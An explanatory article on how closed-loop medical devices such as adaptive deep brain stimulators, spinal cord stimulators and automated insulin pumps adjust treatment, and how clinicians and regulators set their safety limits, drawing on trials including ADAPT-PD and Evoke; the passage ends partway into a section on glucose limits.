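# Algorithms that adjust treatment on patients, and how their safety limits are set

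## How an algorithm adjusts treatment while a patient is receiving it

A closed-loop device measures something in a patient's body and automatically adjusts the patient's treatment to match. Insulin pumps that follow a glucose sensor are the most familiar kind, and some brain and spinal stimulators, anaesthesia systems and ventilators work the same way. A doctor can judge a fixed dose before the patient takes it, but prescribing a closed-loop device means agreeing in advance to every dose the algorithm might select, often when no clinician is watching. The patient's safety therefore depends largely on the limits people set for the algorithm beforehand.

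Much of the research on such limits concerns electrical stimulation of the nervous system. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon implants electrodes in the brain, and a pulse generator under the skin sends current through them. Parkinson's disease is the most common reason for the operation. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026) also lists essential tremor, epilepsy and obsessive-compulsive disorder among the approved uses. A clinician sets the amplitude (the strength of each pulse, in volts or milliamps), the pulse width (how long each pulse lasts) and the frequency, and conventional DBS runs at those settings day and night. Adaptive DBS varies the amplitude automatically. The US Food and Drug Administration has so far approved adaptive DBS only for Parkinson's disease, according to *Translational prospectives for deep brain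 stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*.

Spinal cord stimulation uses similar hardware. The electrodes usually lie just outside the membrane that surrounds the spinal cord, and most patients have them to treat chronic pain. A cough or a change of posture shifts the cord relative to the electrodes, so the effect of a constant current varies.

### The feedback loop

The simplest adaptive stimulator follows a single rule, such as raising the current when a signal recorded from the brain exceeds a threshold. In many people with Parkinson's disease, the brain region around the electrode shows strong rhythmic activity at roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second. This beta activity tends to rise with slowness and stiffness and to fall when medication takes effect, and the electrodes that deliver the current can also record it. Benjaber, Zamora and colleagues (2025), in *A clinical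 grade neurostimulation implant for hierarchical control of physiological activity*, programmed such a rule into an implant on a laboratory bench. The implant delivered 0.5 milliamps at baseline and raised the current to 3 milliamps whenever beta power exceeded the threshold.

Engineers divide a loop like this into standard parts. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, identify them in the stimulator used in ADAPT-PD, a large trial of adaptive DBS at home. A sensor samples the brain signal 250 times a second, and the device computes the power in a narrow band around the patient's own peak. A comparator checks that power against the threshold. A controller turns the result into a command, and an actuator, here the stimulation engine, delivers the current. The current changes the patient's brain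 activity, and the sensor records the change, closing the loop. Any outside influence, such as a dose of medication or an electrical artefact from the heartbeat, counts as a disturbance.

Written out, the single-threshold rule in that trial is short:

- if beta power stays above *θ*, move the current up to *I*max;
- if beta power stays below *θ*, move the current down to *I*min.

The clinician chooses how long "stays" means, from 200 to 500 milliseconds. The current then takes 250 milliseconds by default to move from one limit to the other, and the device ignores the signal for a further 550 milliseconds so that the change in stimulation does not trigger another. People supply all the numbers. The clinician finds *I*max and *I*min by examining the patient. To set *θ*, the clinician records beta power for 30 seconds with the stimulation off and for 30 seconds at *I*max, and the default threshold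 is 75% of the way between the two averages. In the trial, adjustment continued for up to two months afterward.

### Control, adaptation and exploration

This stimulator is a controller that responds to measurements by a fixed rule and does not learn. It responds to the same beta reading in the same way in the first week and the fiftieth, unless a clinician reprograms it. The name "adaptive DBS" is misleading because "adaptive" refers only to changes in the current.

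A fixed rule works as long as the conditions it was tuned for persist. Benjaber and colleagues fed their implant a simulated brain signal that followed the daily rhythm recorded from one patient. With a threshold chosen for daytime beta activity, the implant increased its current as expected during the day but never at night, when beta power drops with sleep. The beta activity that persists at night is linked to disrupted sleep, so the patient could be undertreated. Their remedy was a timetable written in advance. The implant followed the beta rule from 06:00 to 22:00, then delivered a steady 1 milliamp, rising to 3 milliamps if a motion sensor detected the patient getting up.

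Adaptation means changing the rule itself based on how the patient has responded, and insulin pumps are the everyday example. Most automated systems adjust insulin about every five minutes, using a forecast of glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026). One of them, the Omnipod 5, also revises its estimate of how much background insulin the wearer needs each time the wearer replaces the disposable pump, usually at least every 72 hours. Recent days count for more than older ones in this estimate, but published descriptions differ on how far back the calculation reaches. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a European position statement, gives six days, while *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports*, a German and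 Austrian guideline, gives the greatest weight to the last 12 to 15 days.

The insulin need that the pump estimates changes over time. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*, median insulin use among children aged 6 to 11 rose from 10.8 units a day in their first month on the Omnipod 5 to 12.6 in the third, and teenagers used about twice as much. A rule tuned to the first month would have been out of date by the third. Another pump, the iLet, starts from the patient's body weight alone, so adaptation has to account for nearly everything else about the patient's need.

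An algorithm can also explore, which means choosing a setting partly to learn its effect and not only because it expects that setting to be best. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated rats' brains during a test of mental flexibility. After every trial, an algorithm updated its model of how reaction time depended on the current and picked the next current to try. In all six rats, it settled on a current that shortened reaction times. While searching, an algorithm of this kind will sometimes try a new current instead of the best one it has found so far.

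The pump chooses each dose because it predicts that the dose will bring glucose towards the target, not as an experiment, and anything it learns is a by-product. Whether an algorithm is treating or experimenting depends on why it chose the dose, and a log may not show this even when it records an unfamiliar amount of insulin. Adaptation can also gradually take a patient to doses nobody has tested, so it needs its own limits. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* notes that the Omnipod 5 restricts how high its background rate can adapt.

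Clinicians also explore settings, and they find the limit by reaching it. In the standard procedure described in *DBS Programming*, the clinician tests each electrode contact in turn, raising the amplitude in steps of 0.5 volts or milliamps until a side effect appears and persists. The patient is awake in the room while the clinician operates the controls.

### A fast loop and a slow loop

A single device can control treatment and explore new settings at different speeds. *Bayesian adaptive dual control of deep brain stimulation in a computational model* (Grado, Johnson and Netoff, 2018) presents a controller that does this and tests it on a simulated brain with Parkinson's disease. An inner loop read the simulated beta rhythm every millisecond and delivered a stimulation pulse when the rhythm reached a certain point in its cycle, provided that beta power was above a threshold. Every 20 seconds,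 an outer loop chose a new trigger point, threshold and amplitude for the inner loop. It waited 10 seconds for the simulated brain to settle, then averaged beta power over the next 10 before choosing again.

The outer loop used Bayesian optimisation, a search method that fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every setting *x*, tried or untried, the model gives a predicted beta power *μ*(*x*) and an uncertainty *σ*(*x*). The next setting is the one with the lowest value of

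*μ*(*x*) − *κσ*(*x*).

The number *κ* sets how much the algorithm explores. Suppose a familiar setting has a predicted beta power of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and an untried setting has 13 with an uncertainty of 4. With *κ* = 2, the scores are 8 and 5, and the algorithm chooses the untried setting, although the model predicts that it will be worse. With *κ* = 0.5, the scores are 9.5 and 11, and the algorithm keeps the familiar one. Grado and colleagues chose a low level of exploration because they thought patients would probably tolerate little of it, and suggested reducing it further if a patient complained.

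In one run, which searched only for the best trigger point, the optimiser was sampling near the optimum by its sixth try. On the sixteenth it jumped to a distant part of the range, then came back. The researchers measured the effect of such detours as regret, the average gap between the beta power obtained and the lowest obtainable. Over 1,000 simulated runs with all three settings free, regret levelled off at about 2.8 for Bayesian optimisation and 5.4 for another method called DIRect. DIRect found the best setting just as reliably and about as fast, but it never stopped exploring, so a patient would have kept receiving worse settings after the best one was known.

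These results come from a model whose conditions favour the algorithm. The simulated patient could not suffer side effects, and its response to stimulation stayed the same throughout, whereas a real patient's drifts. Grado and colleagues suggest discarding old observations to deal with drift, but then the algorithm has to test the same settings again, and the patient has to bear the poor ones. When they made the beta measurement noisy enough, the optimiser did no better in the long run than continuous stimulation. A real outer loop would also be far slower, since judging one setting takes minutes in a clinic and may take hours or days at home.

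For now, a clinician usually serves as the outer loop, so this tuning stops when the patient goes home. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) still lists automated tuning as a task for later research. One reason to automate it is that newer electrodes can steer current in different directions, which creates more settings than a clinician can work through by hand. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* puts the number of possible configurations at 10¹⁰ or more. Researchers have already applied Bayesian optimisation to stimulation settings for epilepsy, depression, Parkinson's disease and spinal cord injury, according to *Bayesian optimization to select electrical stimulation parameters for neuromodulation* (2026).

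### Objectives and constraints

An objective is the quantity the algorithm tries to improve, such as beta power in the simulation. A safety constraint is a condition that every setting the algorithm tries must meet, no matter how much benefit breaking it might bring. The algorithm minimises *f*(*x*) subject to *g*(*x*) ≤ *c*, where *x* is the setting, *f* measures symptoms, *g* measures harm and *c* is the maximum acceptable harm.

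Grado and colleagues propose that patients report their side effects and that the algorithm add a weighted penalty for them, so that it minimises a single score, *f*(*x*) + *w*·*g*(*x*). They acknowledge that somebody must then choose *w*. Whatever the choice, a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty. If a side effect adds 3 points and the setting that causes it lowers the symptom score by 4, the algorithm will favour that setting. The algorithm also learns to avoid a harmful setting only after the patient has experienced it or a similar one. A constraint, by contrast, has to hold the first time a setting is tried, so the algorithm needs some basis for classing the setting as safe before using it.

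In simulations based on typical effects of stimulation and drugs, *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* found that standard optimisation methods sampled the boundaries of the permitted range too often, because the model was least certain there and these methods explore uncertain settings. The paper warns that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure. It also notes that a patient's safe region need not be a box, with a separate minimum and maximum for each setting. For example, a current that is harmless with short pulses may be too strong with long ones.

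### The therapeutic window

For a single setting such as amplitude, the safe and useful region is called the therapeutic window. It runs from the lowest dose that helps to the highest that causes no unacceptable side effect. *Role of Neurosurgical Interventions in the Treatment of Movement Disorders* cites measurements made during DBS surgery. Wrist rigidity disappeared at 0.94 volts, tingling began at 2 volts and eye movement disturbances began at 3. The window was therefore about 1 volt wide if tingling was unacceptable and about 2 volts wide if the patient could live with it, and a person has to judge which limit to use.

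Windows differ between patients partly because electrodes end up in slightly different places, so current that spreads beyond the target reaches different fibres first. They also depend on the other settings, such as pulse duration. *Pulse duration settings in subthalamic stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2017) reports a double-blind comparison of 15 patients in which the window was significantly wider with 30-microsecond pulses than with 60-microsecond pulses.

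A single patient's window also changes over time. Fleming, Orłowski and colleagues (2020) note in *Self-Tuning Deep Brain Stimulation Controller for Suppression of Beta Oscillations* that a well-tuned controller may stop fitting the patient because of daily variation in symptoms and the progress of the disease. Medication shifts the window within hours. In ADAPT-PD, clinicians looked for the upper limit of the permitted range with the patient off medication and the lower limit with the patient on it.

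In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a patient describes how his adaptive stimulator kept dropping to the lowest amplitude his clinic had allowed for several weeks. That level suited him during sleep, but during the day he moved more slowly, his speech slurred, he froze more often and he fell a few times. He could not adjust the range himself, and he eventually switched back to continuous stimulation. One patient's account cannot establish whether the threshold, the beta signal or the disease was at fault. But by his description, the current stayed within the permitted range and the harm came from too little treatment, a risk that is easy to forget when discussing safety limits.

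Anyone who sets a limit on such a device has to decide how to express it, whether as a maximum current, a minimum blood glucose, a clinician's approval or an accepted probability of harm. They also have to decide what signal shows that the limit has been reached. A sensor can track glucose or beta power, but the patient's own report may be the best available measure of tingling or low mood. If the algorithm is to explore, it will sometimes come close to the limit to learn where it is, which raises the question of who may permit that and on what evidence.

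## Fixed limits on the dose in brain and spinal stimulation

The simplest safety constraint is a fixed limit on the dose. A clinician or manufacturer sets it before treatment begins, and the algorithm can choose any dose within it. The limit holds even when the sensor is wrong, which suits an implant that a patient uses at home for years. However, the limit has to be set correctly at the start and remain correct as the disease and medication change.

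### Kinds of bound on delivery

Closed-loop devices of very different types share a few kinds of bound. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a document of non-binding advice to manufacturers, lists four. For a stimulator delivering a current *I*(*t*), they can take these forms:

- upper and lower limits: *I*min ≤ *I*(*t*) ≤ *I*max;
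- rate of change: the current moves by no more than *r* milliamps per second;
- total over time: the charge delivered in any period of a given length stays below *C*;
- overshoot and undershoot: on its way to a new level, the current passes that level by no more than *δ*.

A lower limit matters where too little treatment is dangerous. FDA's example is an anaesthesia machine, which should never deliver gas with less than 21% oxygen. A limit on the rate of change keeps a device from swinging back and forth as it corrects its own corrections. A limit on the total matters especially for drugs, because some of what the device has already given may not have acted yet, and FDA advises counting that part too. The same delay often causes overshoot, because a controller that keeps raising the dose until the measurement responds will go too far if the response is slow.

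Adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease relies mainly on the upper limit, the lower limit and the rate of change.

### Tissue damage and side effects

Stimulation has two upper limits. The first is the point at which the current injures the tissue around the electrode. This limit depends on the electrode and the pulse, and researchers estimated it from animal experiments. The second is the point at which the current causes unacceptable side effects, such as tingling or slurred speech, and a clinician has to find it in each patient.

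Tissue injury depends on electric charge. The charge in one phase of a pulse, *Q*, is the current multiplied by the pulse width. Dividing *Q* by the surface area of the electrode contact gives the charge density, *D*. In 1992 Shannon proposed a boundary between damaging and harmless combinations of the two:

log *D* = *k* − log *Q*

Here *Q* is in microcoulombs, *D* is in microcoulombs per square centimetre, and the logarithms are to base 10. The rule is equivalent to *D* × *Q* = 10*ᵏ*, so a contact that delivers more charge per pulse must do so at a lower charge density. *NeurostimML* (Li, Frederick and colleagues, 2024) gives the proposed boundary as a value of *k* between 1.5 and 2.0. It also reports that the FDA approved a separate limit of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre for DBS stimulators with contacts of 0.06 square centimetres.

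A 3-milliamp pulse lasting 60 microseconds carries 0.18 microcoulombs. Spread over a contact of 0.06 square centimetres, that is 3 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a tenth of the FDA's limit. On Shannon's scale, log 3 + log 0.18 is about −0.27, far below 1.5. With the same contact and pulse width, the current would have to be about 23 milliamps to reach the stricter end of Shannon's boundary and 30 milliamps to reach the FDA's limit. Patients with DBS usually receive 2 or 3 milliamps, and a clinician who raises the current in small steps will see side effects long before tissue damage becomes likely.

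The margin shrinks with the electrode. For a round contact of diameter *d* and a pulse of width *T*, Shannon's rule gives a threshold current of

*I* = (*d* / 2*T*) × √(π × 10*ᵏ*),

a form that *Postsurgical Pathologies Associated with Intradural Electrical Stimulation in the Central Nervous System* uses for spinal cord stimulation. Halving the diameter halves the permitted current. The animal experiments in *Hypothalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Reduces Weight Gain in an Obesity-Animal Model* used contacts of 0.01 square centimetres. On one of those, the pulse in the example would reach 18 microcoulombs per square centimetre, more than half the FDA's limit.

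Shannon's equation is also a rough guide. He based it on damage to the cortex of cats under electrodes placed outside the brain's outer membrane. When Li and colleagues checked it against 387 combinations of settings from 58 studies, it classified 63.9% correctly. Calling every combination safe would have been correct for about 51%. The errors run in both directions. Some cochlear implants have exceeded 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre without loss of nerve function, while very small electrodes have damaged tissue below both limits. Electrode material matters too. *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode* reports no tissue damage in animals from coated electrodes at up to 255 microcoulombs per square centimetre.

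Shannon wrote that a fuller model would include pulse rate, pulse duration, duty cycle and length of exposure. Li and colleagues trained a machine-learning model that used several of these, and it reached 88.3%. For a standard DBS contact at ordinary settings, the tenfold margin leaves room for considerable error in the equation, and the clinical limit determines the patient's dose.

### Two rules for moving between the limits

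ADAPT-PD, the large trial of adaptive DBS at home, tested two algorithms that move the current between clinical lower and upper limits. The single-threshold algorithm moves it from one limit to the other within a quarter of a second. Bursts of beta activity longer than half a second accompany worse symptoms, and the algorithm is meant to cut them short.

An early version of this rule, described in *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, kept stimulation on less than half the time. Motor scores still improved by 66% when the raters knew which condition was being tested and by 50% when they did not.

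In the trial, when beta power crossed the threshold on one side of the brain, the current changed on both sides. Stanslaski and colleagues explain that the device has to stop reading the signal briefly after every change, so separate changes on the two sides would have interrupted each other's sensing and could have left a patient with too little stimulation. Because both sides change together, a false reading on one side can alter the dose on both.

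The dual-threshold rule is slower and has a range in which nothing happens:

- if beta power is above the upper threshold, raise the current gradually;
- if it is between the thresholds, hold the current where it is;
- if it is below the lower threshold, reduce the current gradually.

Clinicians derive both thresholds from the amplitude limits. With the patient off medication, they set the current to *I*min and record beta power for 30 seconds, and the average becomes the upper threshold. They repeat this at *I*max to get the lower threshold. The weaker current gives the higher threshold because stimulation suppresses beta activity.

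Suppose the limits are 2 and 3 milliamps and the thresholds are 60 and 40 units of beta power. The patient's medication wears off while the current is at 2 milliamps, and beta power rises above 60. Once it has stayed above 60 for the onset time, which the clinician sets between 1.2 and 2 seconds, the current starts to rise. By default it rises 0.4 milliamps a minute, so it takes 2.5 minutes to cross the whole range. After 75 seconds the current has reached 2.5 milliamps, and if beta power has dropped to 55 by then, the current stays at that level. When the next dose of medication brings beta power below 40, the current falls at half the speed it rose. The single-threshold rule would cross the same range 600 times faster than the dual-threshold rule climbs it.

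The speed at which the current changes needs its own limit because rapid increases can cause tingling or nausea, mostly near the top of the range. Wilkins, Melbourne and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the complexities of programming neural adaptive deep brain stimulation*, tested nine patients and found that those with their first stimulator tolerated fast changes better. Patients with a replacement device, who had lived with DBS for longer, rarely tolerated them. If a patient can't tolerate fast changes, the clinician can slow the ramp or lower *I*max, but a severely affected patient may need the higher current, which leaves only the slower ramp.

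### How clinicians choose the two amplitudes

In ADAPT-PD, clinicians set the upper limit with the patient off medication, at the highest constant amplitude that controlled symptoms with minimal side effects. They set the lower limit with the patient on medication, at the lowest constant amplitude that still controlled symptoms. Once the medication had taken full effect, they re-examined the patient and adjusted the lower limit if symptoms broke through.

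Some researchers add an upper limit that does not depend on the examination. In *Beta burst-driven adaptive deep brain stimulation for gait impairment*, Wilkins, Petrucci and colleagues (2025) tried amplitudes in random order, from 25% of each patient's usual setting to a maximum of 125%, even if a patient might have tolerated more.

Early studies often set the lower limit at zero because a patient with low beta activity was thought to need no stimulation. Symptoms sometimes returned, especially tremor. This happened partly because tremor and voluntary movement both reduce beta power, so the device can lower the current when a patient's hand starts to shake, even though it should raise it. A lower limit that still controls tremor reduces the harm from this error, so ADAPT-PD gave every patient a lower limit that still brought acceptable benefit.

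A weakness of this method is that clinicians test each limit mainly in the medication state it is meant for, but a misreading can bring stimulation to either limit in the other state.

| | Current at the lower limit | Current at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Medication worn off** | Slowness, stiffness or tremor may return | Clinicians set the upper limit here |
| **Medication working** | Clinicians set the lower limit here | Involuntary movement may appear |

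If the beta signal always tracked the patient's state, the device would spend little time in the conditions at the top left or bottom right of the table. To protect the patient when the signal is wrong, a limit must be tolerable in those conditions too.

### ADAPT-PD

ADAPT-PD enrolled 68 people with Parkinson's disease at ten centres in the United States, Canada and Europe. All already had DBS electrodes and were stable on continuous stimulation. After a month of monitoring on their usual settings, they spent up to two months having the adaptive settings adjusted. Those who tolerated both algorithms then used each for 30 days in random order, without knowing which was which. Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, the manufacturer's summary, reports that 45 of the 68 patients reached this stage and 30 of those tried both algorithms. The 23 who didn't reach it had left, mostly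 because of screening criteria or personal reasons.

For the main outcome, patients recorded their own state in a diary every half hour for at least three days, though the reliability of this method is a separate question. The outcome was "on" time, the hours when symptoms are well controlled, excluding hours with troublesome dyskinesia, the involuntary movement that too much treatment can cause. A patient counted as a success if this time did not fall much below its level on continuous stimulation, and the trial required at least half the patients to meet this standard.

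*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that 91% of patients met the goal with the dual threshold and 79% with the single threshold. These figures depend on a definition of "much below" that the investigators added after the fact, which allowed a loss of less than two hours a day. The original criterion allowed a loss of up to one standard deviation. Medtronic presents the two-hour criterion as the primary endpoint without mentioning that it was added later.

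In this case the change probably did not make the result look better. *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, an earlier conference report by Bronte-Stewart, gives the share of patients with similar "on" time as 95% for the dual threshold and 92% for the single. *Patients pick Medtronic adaptive DBS over traditional technology*, in Parkinson's News Today, gives 95% and 87%. The two-hour figures are lower than either set, so the added criterion appears to be the stricter one. The goal itself is a larger concern, because a patient who lost an hour and a half of good time every day would still have counted as a success. Even so, about one in five patients on the single threshold did not meet it.

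On average, patients gained 1.3 hours of good time a day with the dual threshold and 0.6 hours with the single. But everyone used continuous stimulation first and knew when the adaptive phase began, so hope, extra attention from clinicians and two months of fine-tuning could all have contributed. Medtronic acknowledges that the trial cannot show that adaptive stimulation is superior. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Initiative Research Leads to FDA Approval of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* calls ADAPT-PD a randomised trial and credits its results for the US approval, but patients were randomised only between the two adaptive algorithms. Average energy use fell by 15% with the single threshold and, by Medtronic's figures, by 13% with the dual. All but one of the 45 patients chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

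While clinicians were still adjusting the settings, about 23% of patients had worse Parkinson's symptoms and about 25% had dyskinesia. The first settings therefore often had a lower limit that was too low, an upper limit that was too high, or thresholds that kept the current at the wrong limit. Reprogramming resolved every stimulation-related problem in this phase except one case of insomnia. In the 30-day evaluation periods, 8 of 35 patients on the single threshold and 5 of 40 on the dual threshold had stimulation-related side effects, none of them serious.

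Patients could also pause the adaptive algorithm whenever they felt it was working badly, which returned them to their old continuous settings. The trial's good safety record reflects the combination of limits, repeated correction by clinicians and the option to pause, so it does not show that limits set on the first day would have been safe if left unchanged.

### A blinded comparison in four patients

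*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2024) reports a much smaller blinded trial, in which four men received adaptive and continuous stimulation at home in random order. The treatment switched every two to seven days, according to NIH's *Self-adjusting brain pacemaker may help reduce Parkinson’s disease symptoms* (2024), and each man's most troublesome symptom improved by roughly half compared with continuous stimulation. Three of the four could often tell when they were on adaptive stimulation because they felt better, which weakens the blinding but would also be expected if the treatment worked.

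Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2023) explain the limits in an earlier account of the trial, *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, which covers three patients. They looked for a high amplitude that relieved slowness and a low amplitude that avoided dyskinesia or slurred speech. Stimulation never dropped to zero. The comparison with continuous stimulation was demanding, because specialists had spent between 11 and 31 months optimising each patient's continuous settings.

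The researchers found that beta power no longer tracked symptoms reliably once the stimulator was running. Gamma power, at 65 to 70 cycles a second, tracked them better. It is high when a patient has too much movement, so the rule lowered the current when gamma power rose, the opposite of a rule based on beta power. The three patients spent about 75% of their waking hours at the high amplitude and received about 15% more electrical energy than on continuous stimulation.

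At night they spent 96% of the time at the high amplitude, because gamma activity fades during sleep. Beta activity fades too, but a beta-controlled device then reduces the current to its lower limit. A patient may therefore spend hours at the lower limit under beta control, or at the upper limit under gamma control, for reasons unrelated to symptoms. With gamma control, the upper limit has to be tolerable all night.

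Two patients from this trial stayed on adaptive stimulation for a further year. Yao, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) counted 5 adjustments to the algorithm in one patient and 17 in the other in *Full-year Open-label Tracking of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson’s Disease*. On average, about two-thirds of the adjustments changed the high or low amplitude. The strength of the brain signal also drifted in three of the four hemispheres, which altered how much stimulation the patients received. The limits were fixed only between visits, and people changed them every few weeks or months.

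### When movement looks like disease

Doctors in Berlin had more difficulty programming the commercial dual-threshold system for eight patients. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) report in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* that patients needed 4 to 13 programming visits before they reached satisfactory settings or gave up. Six of the eight stayed on adaptive stimulation. Average wellbeing, which patients rated at home, rose from 5.9 to 6.7 points, but they knew which treatment they were getting. Dyskinesia eased in four patients and worsened in three.

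Four of the eight patients had periods of dyskinesia during the adjustment phase even though the current was following the signal as intended. The doctors suspected the signal was at fault. Movement can create electrical artefacts in the recording, and the device counts some of that noise as beta power.

Suppose the thresholds are 250 and 500 in the device's own units and the patient's medication is working well, so that true beta power is 200. The device should reduce the current. But if the patient already has involuntary movements (dyskinesia) that add 350 units of noise, the reading is 550 and the device raises the current. More current worsens the dyskinesia and adds more noise, so the error grows and the current keeps rising.

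Busch and colleagues offer this loop as a possible explanation for the four patients, and they confirmed the artefact in one. They recorded that patient's brain signal in the clinic, first during walking and then at rest. During walking, power rose across a broad range of frequencies, mostly because of artefact, and the current climbed until the patient stopped. Movement can therefore drive the stimulator, but it remains uncertain whether dyskinesia did so in the other patients.

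They made three changes for this patient:

- They used the signal from the right side of the brain only, where there was less artefact.
- They lowered the upper limit on the current.
- They lengthened the onset time to 3.6 seconds.

The lower cap breaks the cycle if the highest permitted current is too weak to provoke dyskinesia. A false reading can still push the current to the cap, but the movement no longer grows and stops adding to the signal. The lower cap also leaves less stimulation in reserve for the hours when medication wears off. Busch and colleagues therefore advise testing the upper limit with the patient both on and off medication, and gradually restoring the original cap once the signal is reliable.

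The longer onset time breaks the cycle at an earlier step, because a two-second burst of artefact no longer changes the current. The delay hardly affects a dual-threshold device, whose current takes minutes to cross its range anyway. It would be too long for a single-threshold device, which has to respond to bursts lasting about half a second. An onset time of a few seconds also cannot screen out noise that stays above the threshold throughout a long walk. The doctors made all three changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

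The lower limit also caused problems. When the doctors chose it with the patient on medication, it was too low in four of the eight, at a stage when the thresholds did not yet track beta power properly. In such cases, they recommend checking the minimum effective current with the patient off medication. This advice and their advice on the upper limit fill in the two untested corners of the table above.

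A stimulator can also be designed to respond to movement. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) describes one that recognises walking from brain activity and switches to an amplitude chosen for gait. In three patients it improved both walking and the other main symptoms. Clinicians had tested each amplitude for the activity it was meant for, but the device would still deliver the wrong amplitude if it misclassified the activity.

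### Spinal stimulation and epilepsy

Closed-loop spinal cord stimulation for pain uses a signal that reflects the dose much more directly than beta power, which also varies with medication, sleep and movement. Each pulse makes nerve fibres in the cord fire together, and the electrodes record their combined response, called an evoked compound action potential. The device compares the size of this response with a target and adjusts the next pulse. If the patient coughs and the cord moves towards the electrodes, the response grows and the device reduces the current.

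In the Evoke trial, published in 2020, Mekhail, Levy and colleagues tested this approach by randomly assigning 134 people with chronic back and leg pain to closed-loop or fixed-output stimulation. Neither patients nor investigators knew who received which. After three months, 82% of the closed-loop group and 60% of the fixed-output group reported that their pain had at least halved. After a year the figures were 83% and 61%. Side effects were similar in the two groups. This is stronger evidence for feedback itself than ADAPT-PD provides, because the comparison with constant stimulation was randomised and blinded.

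A spinal stimulator still needs an upper limit on its current. If a fault made the recorded response look too small, the rule would keep raising the current for as long as the reading stayed low, and only that limit would protect the patient from a painful jolt.

Responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy limits the dose by presetting the strength and length of each burst of stimulation. A device in the skull monitors the brain's electrical activity and delivers a short burst when it detects a pattern that a clinician has selected. Oehrn and colleagues call this contingent stimulation, to distinguish it from adaptive DBS, in which the current is always on and only its strength varies. Contingent stimulation suits disorders that come in attacks, since the patient does not need treatment between them. The current is normally zero between bursts, whereas a lower limit of zero let symptoms return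 in Parkinson's disease.

In the main trial, which Morrell and colleagues published in 2011, surgeons implanted the device in 191 people whose seizures had resisted drugs. During the blinded phase, seizures fell by 38% in those with stimulation switched on and by 17% in those with it off. A false detection gives the patient one unnecessary burst, which ends by itself. The total dose is the number of bursts multiplied by the charge in each, so a cap on the number of bursts also caps the total dose. The device can also miss a seizure, and a limit on delivery does not protect against that.

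### What a cap leaves undetected

A fixed limit caps the harm that a wrong signal can do, but it does not show that the signal is wrong. At the first follow-up visit in Berlin, the current was within its limits but stuck at the upper or lower one in 6 of 16 hemispheres. A current stuck at the upper limit may mean that the patient's symptoms are severe, that movement is contaminating the signal or that somebody set the threshold too low, and the right response differs in each case.

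Time spent at a limit can be a sign of a problem. The FDA recommends that a device alert its user when delivery has stayed at the maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target. Finding the cause takes more information, such as readings from a second sensor or the patient's own account. Busch and colleagues suggest that future devices reject readings too extreme to be brain activity, which would catch large artefacts but miss those small enough to pass as brain activity.

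Clinicians can, however, check in advance whether the limits are safe when the signal is uninformative. Before switching on their adaptive algorithm, Wilkins and colleagues varied the current at random between *I*min and *I*max for several minutes while the seated patient reported any tingling or other sensation. If the patient could not tolerate the changes, they slowed the ramp. They later compared the adaptive treatment with random stimulation that had the same limits and ramp speed. A few minutes in a chair cannot reproduce a day of walking, eating and taking pills, but the test does show whether the patient can tolerate the kind of erratic stimulation that a faulty sensor will eventually cause.

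Limits that pass such a test tend to be narrow. Among the Berlin patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation, the upper and lower limits differed by an average of 0.58 milliamps. In those who kept the same electrode contact, the upper limit was about 11% above their previous constant setting and the lower limit about 16% below it. A range this small limits the harm from a bad signal, but it reduces the possible benefit from a good one in the same proportion.

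## Limits on the patient's measured state in automated insulin delivery

The Berlin patients on adaptive DBS managed with limits about half a milliamp apart, but insulin needs vary widely. A person with type 1 diabetes may need almost no insulin during an afternoon of exercise and then 8 units at dinner, and a cap high enough for dinner would allow a dangerous dose at bedtime. Automated insulin systems therefore set limits on glucose as well as on the dose. They may deliver widely varying amounts, but cut delivery when they forecast that glucose will fall too low.

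Insulin moves glucose out of the blood, and people with type 1 diabetes make little or none of it. With too little insulin, blood glucose rises, and after some hours the blood can turn acidic, a potentially fatal condition called diabetic ketoacidosis. Too much insulin can cause hypoglycaemia, a glucose level below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). An episode is severe if the person needs someone else's help, for instance because of confusion or a seizure. Trials usually report time in range, the percentage of sensor readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

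### Limiting the dose and limiting the outcome

A pump can check a limit on the dose before delivering anything. A limit on the outcome applies to the patient's glucose, *G*:

*G*(*t* + *h*) ≥ 70 mg/dL

for every delay *h* during which the insulin is still acting. No pump can check this condition, because it concerns the future. The pump uses a forecast instead, written *Ĝ*, and follows a rule such as:

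- if *Ĝ*(*t* + 30 minutes) ≤ 70 mg/dL, deliver no background insulin.

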